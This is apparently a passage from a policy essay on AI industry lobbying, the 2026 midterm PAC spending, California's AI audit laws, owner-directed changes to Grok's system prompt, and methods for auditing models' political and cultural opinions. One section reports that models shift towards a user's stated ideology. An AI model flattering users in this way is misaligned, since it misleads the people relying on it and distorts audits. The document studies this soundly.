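A company can set the agenda by supplying the first draft. Interviewees gave the example of companies' voluntary safety policies, which legislators can use as a template. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

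Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern, and one of those three thought this was irrelevant when training a model already costs a billion dollars.

The counts show which channels these experts considered important, not how well any channel works. People also recognise items on a list more readily than they think of them unprompted. The researchers did not choose their interviewees at random, and they excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the companies accused of influence had no chance to reply. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured US AI policy at the time. The low count for donations is out of date, because the interviews took place more than a year before AI investors set up their main election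 fund.

### AI companies as a new interest group

Callander, who described regulation as a race against a growing industry, also argues that an interest group's political power depends on how many votes its firms and suppliers account for, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has and whether its votes are in places that decide elections. A very large company can therefore have little political power.

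Callander suggests that regulators use this gap by keeping the richest parts of the industry in separate firms from the parts with many jobs and an appealing message, so that no firm has everything it needs to dominate. He also hopes that market competitors will oppose each other in politics. Waiting until the risks are clear is not an easy alternative, because regulators can learn much of what they need to know only as people use AI, which is also how the industry grows.

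His essay makes a theoretical argument and has no data on AI lobbying. He uses the cryptocurrency industry as a cautionary example, which he says was the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. The 2026 midterms were a first test of whether AI companies could do the same.

### Spending on both sides of the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future began in August 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on official spending records, says the network's main aim is a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Public First formed in response and supports stronger rules.

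The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Leading the Future (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that its main committee started the year with $39.3 million, raised another $25.2 million by the end of March and spent $13.4 million.

Public First's money is harder to trace because much of it passes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has disclosed giving the nonprofit $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The nonprofit said in June that it had raised $80 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*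 attributed half of this to Anthropic, but a source told Axios that the company had given nothing beyond the first $20 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its staff also gave personally to Public First's committees.

The results below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report that NDTV Profit published after the election, and from the tracker's page on each network, including Citation Needed's *Public First*.

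| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, according to NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending for or against candidates, according to Citation Needed | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The totals differ partly because they come from different dates and probably because the networks also paid for things other than candidate advertising. The numbers of winners are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it.

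The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Groups supporting Bores spent $19 million, according to Fortune (2026), but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either side.

Backing a winning candidate doesn't guarantee the policy, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Both networks also largely withdrew after the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, published days before the election, which found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

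Public opinion was against the industry. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In Callander's terms, the industry had money but was divided and lacked a sympathetic public. His theory also implies that this opposition may not sway politicians, who can ignore an opinion that doesn't change anyone's vote. HR NEWS reports that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote.

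Each side says it is protecting the public. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs argued that America could lose its economic strength and national security because of bad policy, as Fortune (2025) reported when the network launched. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, according to WYSU (2026). Critics reply that the rules Anthropic promotes would help its own business. Even if the critics are right, rules that most people want would not meet the first condition for capture.

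The new Congress has not yet voted on any AI law, and may pass none, so there is no outcome to compare with these polls. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a network backed by a minority of senators could block a popular bill. Such a failure would be hard to attribute to capture, because Congress also fails to pass popular bills that no industry opposes. If a politician drops a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, that influence does not appear in the spending records.

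### California's audit laws

A bill's successive drafts can show more about influence than election results do. As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. This was close to Ball's proposal for private governance.

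The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called the bill an "immunity shield". It noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and believed that only a handful of organisations would qualify. Certifiers would have audited their own independence from industry, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. Fathom was therefore promoting a rule that could have given it regulatory authority with few competitors.

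By May 2025 that version had been replaced by one that gave certified developers only a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) had a public commission write the standards. Two of its seven members would represent businesses that develop or use AI, and the others would include an academic, a workers' representative and the attorney general.

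Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws, and they may not have interests that would compromise their objectivity. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, but an audit can help a developer limit its legal liability.

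Press accounts that describe leading AI companies as supporting the laws are only partly accurate. OpenAI announced its support for both on the day Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That was too late to change the text, although the company may have lobbied privately before then. Anthropic's call in June for mandatory testing by independent evaluators was not an endorsement of SB 813, which is less strict. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

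The final laws fit the public's general wish for AI safety rules better than the 2025 draft did, so the evidence is against capture by developers or Fathom. Of their provisions, the voluntary audits suit developers most, and no poll shows whether Californians would have preferred compulsory ones.

### Laws passed against industry opposition

California passed other AI laws that parts of the industry opposed. SB 53, from 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported it, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and several others wanted amendments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and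 exempted risk assessments from public disclosure when the models are used only inside a company.

These changes favoured developers, so SB 53 was not simply a defeat for industry. It is less clear that lobbying caused them, because legislators also trim bills to avoid a veto, and Newsom had vetoed a broader AI safety bill the year before.

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the business group CalChamber led the opposition, arguing that the bill's definitions were too broad. The state's federation of labour unions sponsored the bill, so this was a contest between two organised interests. It fits Becker's argument that pressure groups limit each other, though most chatbot users have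 no equivalent of a union.

Laws that passed are also a biased sample, because the most successful lobbying may stop a bill before anyone votes on it.

### The federal order on neutral AI

Governments can press for changes in a model's behaviour as well as in the law. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

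The administration justified the order by saying that some developers had distorted facts to serve an ideology. The order's example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance mostly requires documentation. Agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable-use policy, information about how the model works, and a way for users to report responses that break the principles. The guidance does not list correct answers to political questions.

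The order's general aim of making AI neutral probably has wide support. The participants in Anthropic's 2023 exercise also asked for balanced and objective information. But people who agree that an AI should be neutral often disagree about which responses are neutral, and the president's party opposes every ideology the order names. The order has some democratic authority because voters elected the president who signed it.

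The order formally covers only what the government buys. Its effect could be much wider, since a developer might find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for federal agencies. It would then be hard to tell whether the developer made the change because of the order, because users had complained about bias, or because its staff thought the old responses were wrong.

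### Grok and its owner

The best evidence that somebody changed a chatbot's political answers concerns Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers can quickly change a model's behaviour through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Three episodes in 2025 became public.

| | What happened | xAI's or Musk's account |
|---|---|---|
| February | The prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee made the change without approval, and the company reversed it |
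| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Somebody made an unauthorised change that broke company policy; xAI began publishing Grok's prompts |
| July | Grok's answers changed after Musk criticised them in public | Musk wanted to correct political bias and make Grok seek the truth |

*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (New York Times, 2025) examined the July changes to Grok. When asked about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Grok had named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok named low fertility rates, a longstanding concern of Musk's.

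The newspaper also put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok. By 11 July, its answers to more than half had moved to the right, particularly on the government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Musk could evidently change individual answers overnight, but he did not precisely control Grok's overall politics. Also that month, after xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok posted praise of Hitler. The company apologised and removed the instruction.

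The evidence of influence is much stronger here than in the legislative cases, because the owner announced what he wanted and Grok's answer changed within a day. There is almost no evidence about the members, since nobody asked Grok's users what it should say about Western civilisation, and some of them may have agreed with Musk. There was also no collective process for him to capture. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, Grok was becoming more closely aligned with its operator, but the effect on social alignment is unknown.

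### Private pressure on developers

None of these cases clearly meets both conditions for capture. They do show that AI companies and investors spend heavily to influence the law, that they often oppose each other, and that legislators sometimes overrule them. They also show that an owner can change a chatbot's answers without asking anyone. But they show almost nothing about how often customers, investors and officials privately persuade a developer to change a model.

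Outsiders learned about the change to Grok largely because Musk complained in public and its prompts became visible. A more discreet owner could make the same change unnoticed. A large customer could request different answers about its industry during a contract negotiation, or an official could telephone an executive, without necessarily leaving a public record. American lobbying law requires lobbyists to disclose efforts to influence federal officials, but it does not cover a firm that lobbies a developer about its model.

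The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such pressure is rare. In one of the few public examples of pressure inside a developer, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. That pressure was over political spending, though, and the public heard about it because the donation would have been public too.

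Publishing prompts, as xAI began to do in May 2025, lets outsiders see when the wording changes, but not who asked for the change or what the developer altered through training instead. A public record of who proposed each change, like the one for draft constitutions, could cover both. An independent auditor would still have to check that record against the developer's internal records, because the developer would most like to omit the requests that members most need to see.

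## Testing whether the finished model reflects the members

A record of who asked for each change can expose influence, but it can't show whether the finished model reflects its members. To find that out, an auditor has to compare the model's answers with theirs, in five steps:

1. Choose the issues before seeing any answers. They should include the ones members care about most, because an average over hundreds of questions can hide a large gap on abortion or immigration.
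2. Ask a representative sample of members. Auditors often reuse existing surveys, and *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) argues that no other source covers so many countries while recording who each respondent is. But its main data date from 2017 to 2022, and opinions may have changed since.
3. Collect the model's answers in realistic use. This means testing the product people use, with its system prompt and with questions phrased as users phrase them. A model can respond differently each time, so auditors need to repeat each question. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) asked each one 20 times.
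4. Choose a measure of the distance between the two sets of answers.
5. Report the distance for subgroups as well as overall, since a good average can conceal a group that the model never agrees with.

### Why the standard comes first

Suppose sixty of the hundred members think 16-year-olds should be able to vote and forty think they shouldn't. One model always says yes. Another says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, and a third tosses a coin. If a model says yes with probability *p*, its chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen member is

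0.6 × *p* + 0.4 × (1 − *p*).

This is 60% for the model that always says yes and 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) for the proportional model. The last column of the table instead shows one minus the difference between the model's share of yes answers and the members' share.

| | Agrees with a random member | Agrees with one of the sixty | Agrees with one of the forty | Match with the members' split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
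| Always says yes | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Says yes 60% of the time | 52% | 60% | 40% | 1.00 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |

Each model scores best on a different measure. The model that always says yes has the highest average agreement but never gives the minority's view. The proportional model matches the split of views in the population, and the coin-toss model serves its worst-served camp better than the other models serve theirs. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing the results could make any of the three look best.

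The table has no entry for a model that sets out both sides, because such a model gives neither answer. But the members may want a model like this, since someone can favour votes at 16 without wanting a chatbot to say so. If they have agreed that the AI should set out both sides, the audit should check whether it does and disregard their opinions on the voting age.

### The opinion audits of 2023

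Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls and reported results for 60 demographic groups. For each question, they compared the probability that the model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it.

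Their measure takes account of the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a group says that something worries them "a great deal", on a scale that continues with "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". A model that always says "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that always says "not at all". The 1-Wasserstein distance, *W*, captures this by counting how many steps along the scale the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the group's. Alignment is then the average over all questions of

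1 − *W*/(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of possible answers, leaving out refusals. A perfect match scores 1. In the example, "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three and scores 0.67, while "not at all" scores 0. With only two answers, the formula gives the last column of the table above.

Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was. For most models, the gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The scores of two OpenAI models, one trained only on internet text and the other also trained with human feedback, show what may have changed:

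| | davinci, without feedback | text-davinci-003, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The model with feedback was closer to liberals than to any other group, but it was further from them than the model without feedback was. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, including more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, while real liberals disagree with one another. This loss of variety, a form of preference collapse, moved the model further from every group, and its political tilt made the change larger for conservatives. Asking the models to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought them slightly closer to that group, but they still matched some groups better than others.

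*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar audit across countries, using 2,556 questions and one Anthropic model. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers also varied too little. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

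Asking in Russian did not make the model's answers more Russian. They became more Russian when it was told to answer as a Russian would, but it overshot, calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of Russians. Durmus and colleagues measured similarity with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options, so "a fair amount" and "not at all" would have scored the same in the earlier example.

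### Political slant as users see it

Researchers have since asked people to judge models' responses directly. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymised responses from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as slanted towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. A short instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the perceived slant.

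This is better evidence of what users experience than a questionnaire is, and it is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint when both parties see the same slant. But a slanted model can still reflect its members. If 70% of members held the Democratic position on some topic, a model that reflected them would lean Democratic, and people would be right to notice. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related point that nobody has a good definition of political neutrality, so "bias" has no fixed baseline.

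A single left–right score also leaves a lot out. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight models, which anyone can download. When the models classified news articles, they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. That difference would affect a user who relied on a model to sort the news, even if the model's output contained no opinions.

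### Comparisons between countries

The Western tilt that Durmus and colleagues found has also appeared in other companies' models. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reviews a 2024 comparison of five GPT models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the models which culture to represent brought their answers closer to those from most countries, but errors remained.

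Models also tend to make countries look too similar. When the models in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) portrayed different countries, the results clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, far from the survey values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared survey data with the results of 150,000 model queries and concluded that advanced models do not reflect the diversity of human values. A model whose answers fall near the middle of the scales can be fairly close to many countries on average while resembling none of them, so auditors should report the variety of its answers as well as their average.

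The human survey data in these comparisons has problems too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites a warning that the World Values Survey's value scales may not mean the same thing outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If so, part of a measured gap between a model and Egyptian respondents, for example, could come from the questionnaire.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Developers test their models against their own standards. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from two opposing political perspectives, and a model does well if it helps both sides with equal depth and equally strong evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus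 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal, which seems right. It tested its own models with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, and GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt, so the test conditions weren't quite the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. GPT-5 agreed with it on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Graders that agree can still miss the same things, and the two models sometimes differed over what to count. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

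OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with each topic approached from five political angles. A GPT-5 model graded the responses for five faults, including one-sided coverage and opinions presented as the model's own. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than its predecessors'. Emotionally charged liberal prompts made responses less objective than charged conservative ones did.

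OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because that total includes responses with no political content, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If only one response in a thousand touched on politics, up to a tenth of those could be biased.

Neither company's test uses the members' answers. A model that argued equally well for both sides would get full marks whether the members were split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5. These are good tests for members who want an AI to set out both sides, but they can't show whether the members want that.

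### How far to trust the answers

All these results depend on how the auditor asks the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble by reversing the order of the options.

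They also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The model ranked the countries when it had no neutral option, but when it was offered one, it chose "no preference" every time, for all 11 countries. It may still treat people unequally when a task forces it to choose. The test format should match the use, so a forced choice may be more realistic for tasks like screening job applications, where not everybody can be hired.

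Khan and colleagues tested such a use by asking models to rate rewritten cover letters. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. They also prompted models to answer as people from particular countries. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the models' answers were about twice as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Part of that gap may come from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, since most individuals are also far from their country's average.

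Political wording can also change a model's answers. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Replacing one side's preferred term with the other's reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Models also moved towards the user's position when the user stated an ideology. This can mislead auditors, because a model that repeated every user's opinion would agree with all hundred members on votes at 16 and score better than any model in the table.

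The choice of statistics can also change the conclusion. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) found only a weak correlation between two common distance measures. Both treat each question separately, so they miss how answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose half the members say yes to two questions and the other half say no to both. A model that answers yes or no at random, with equal probability, matches the members exactly on each question, but half the time it gives a combination of answers that no member holds. Libovický recommends taking dozens of samples per question, using several measures, and checking the correlations between answers.

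Even a stable survey answer may not predict what a model does in conversation. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that questionnaire profiles were not a reliable guide to the responses models were likely to give to realistic user queries. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) calls for developers to report scenario-based tests of behaviour alongside stated values. Santurkar and colleagues had already left open whether the leanings they measured would appear in dialogue.

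These criticisms weaken narrow findings more than broad patterns. A small difference between two countries, or the answer to one question, could easily be an accident of format. But when Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompts and shuffled options, their main results held. The leftward slant of American chatbots also appears both in surveys and in users' judgements of full responses, which makes it less likely to be an accident of format. Khan and colleagues recommend that auditors register their methods in advance and have others try to break the results.

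### Finding the step that caused a gap

An audit compares the two ends of a long process. If a model says yes to votes at 16 much less often than its members do, the developer may have asked the wrong people, combined their answers badly, trained the model too hard or added a misleading system prompt. The audit would give the same result in each case. Finding the cause requires comparisons that isolate one step:

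| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The audit itself | The same model with reworded questions and other formats |
| Recruitment | Respondents' answers against those of a representative sample of members |
| Aggregation rule | The same answers combined by different rules |
| Written principles | Models trained on different texts, with everything else the same |
| Reward model | Its predictions against the choices of people, prompts and responses left out of its training |
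| Training on the reward | The finished model against the reward model and the starting model |
| System prompt | The same model with and without it |

Huang and colleagues compared written principles by training two models that differed only in their constitutions. The reward model needs separate checks of how well it generalises to new people, new prompts and new responses, the three kinds of generalisation that Halpern and colleagues list.

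Measuring the gap after each step can mislead the developer about how much each step contributes. Suppose 60% of members favour votes at 16, but the developer recruits online and only 44% of respondents do. The reward model learns the 44% figure correctly. Training with *β* at 10, starting from a model that outputs yes 50% of the time, then reduces that rate to 8%. Recruitment seems to account for 16 points of the gap and training for 36. But if the developer fixed only the recruitment, the same training would turn 60% into 98%. Fixing only the training, so that the model matched the respondents, would give 44%. Because the two faults interact, the developer has to change one step, run the rest again and measure the result, preferably several times, since training runs vary.

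The existing evidence doesn't settle which step matters most. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models trained with human feedback resembled different groups from those trained without it, and that the groups the feedback-trained models resembled were similar to the annotators OpenAI had described for InstructGPT. They warn that the match could be a coincidence, because OpenAI hadn't published the data behind its products. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of RLHF made little difference to whose opinions Anthropic's model resembled. That suggests the mostly English text it learned from mattered more, but adding more feedback from the same North American annotators can't show what effect different annotators would have had.

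Outsiders can reword questions and compare versions of a model if the developer releases them. Usually only the developer can rerun training or examine the reward model, so an independent auditor trying to find out why a model differs from its members needs access to both the training process and the reward model.
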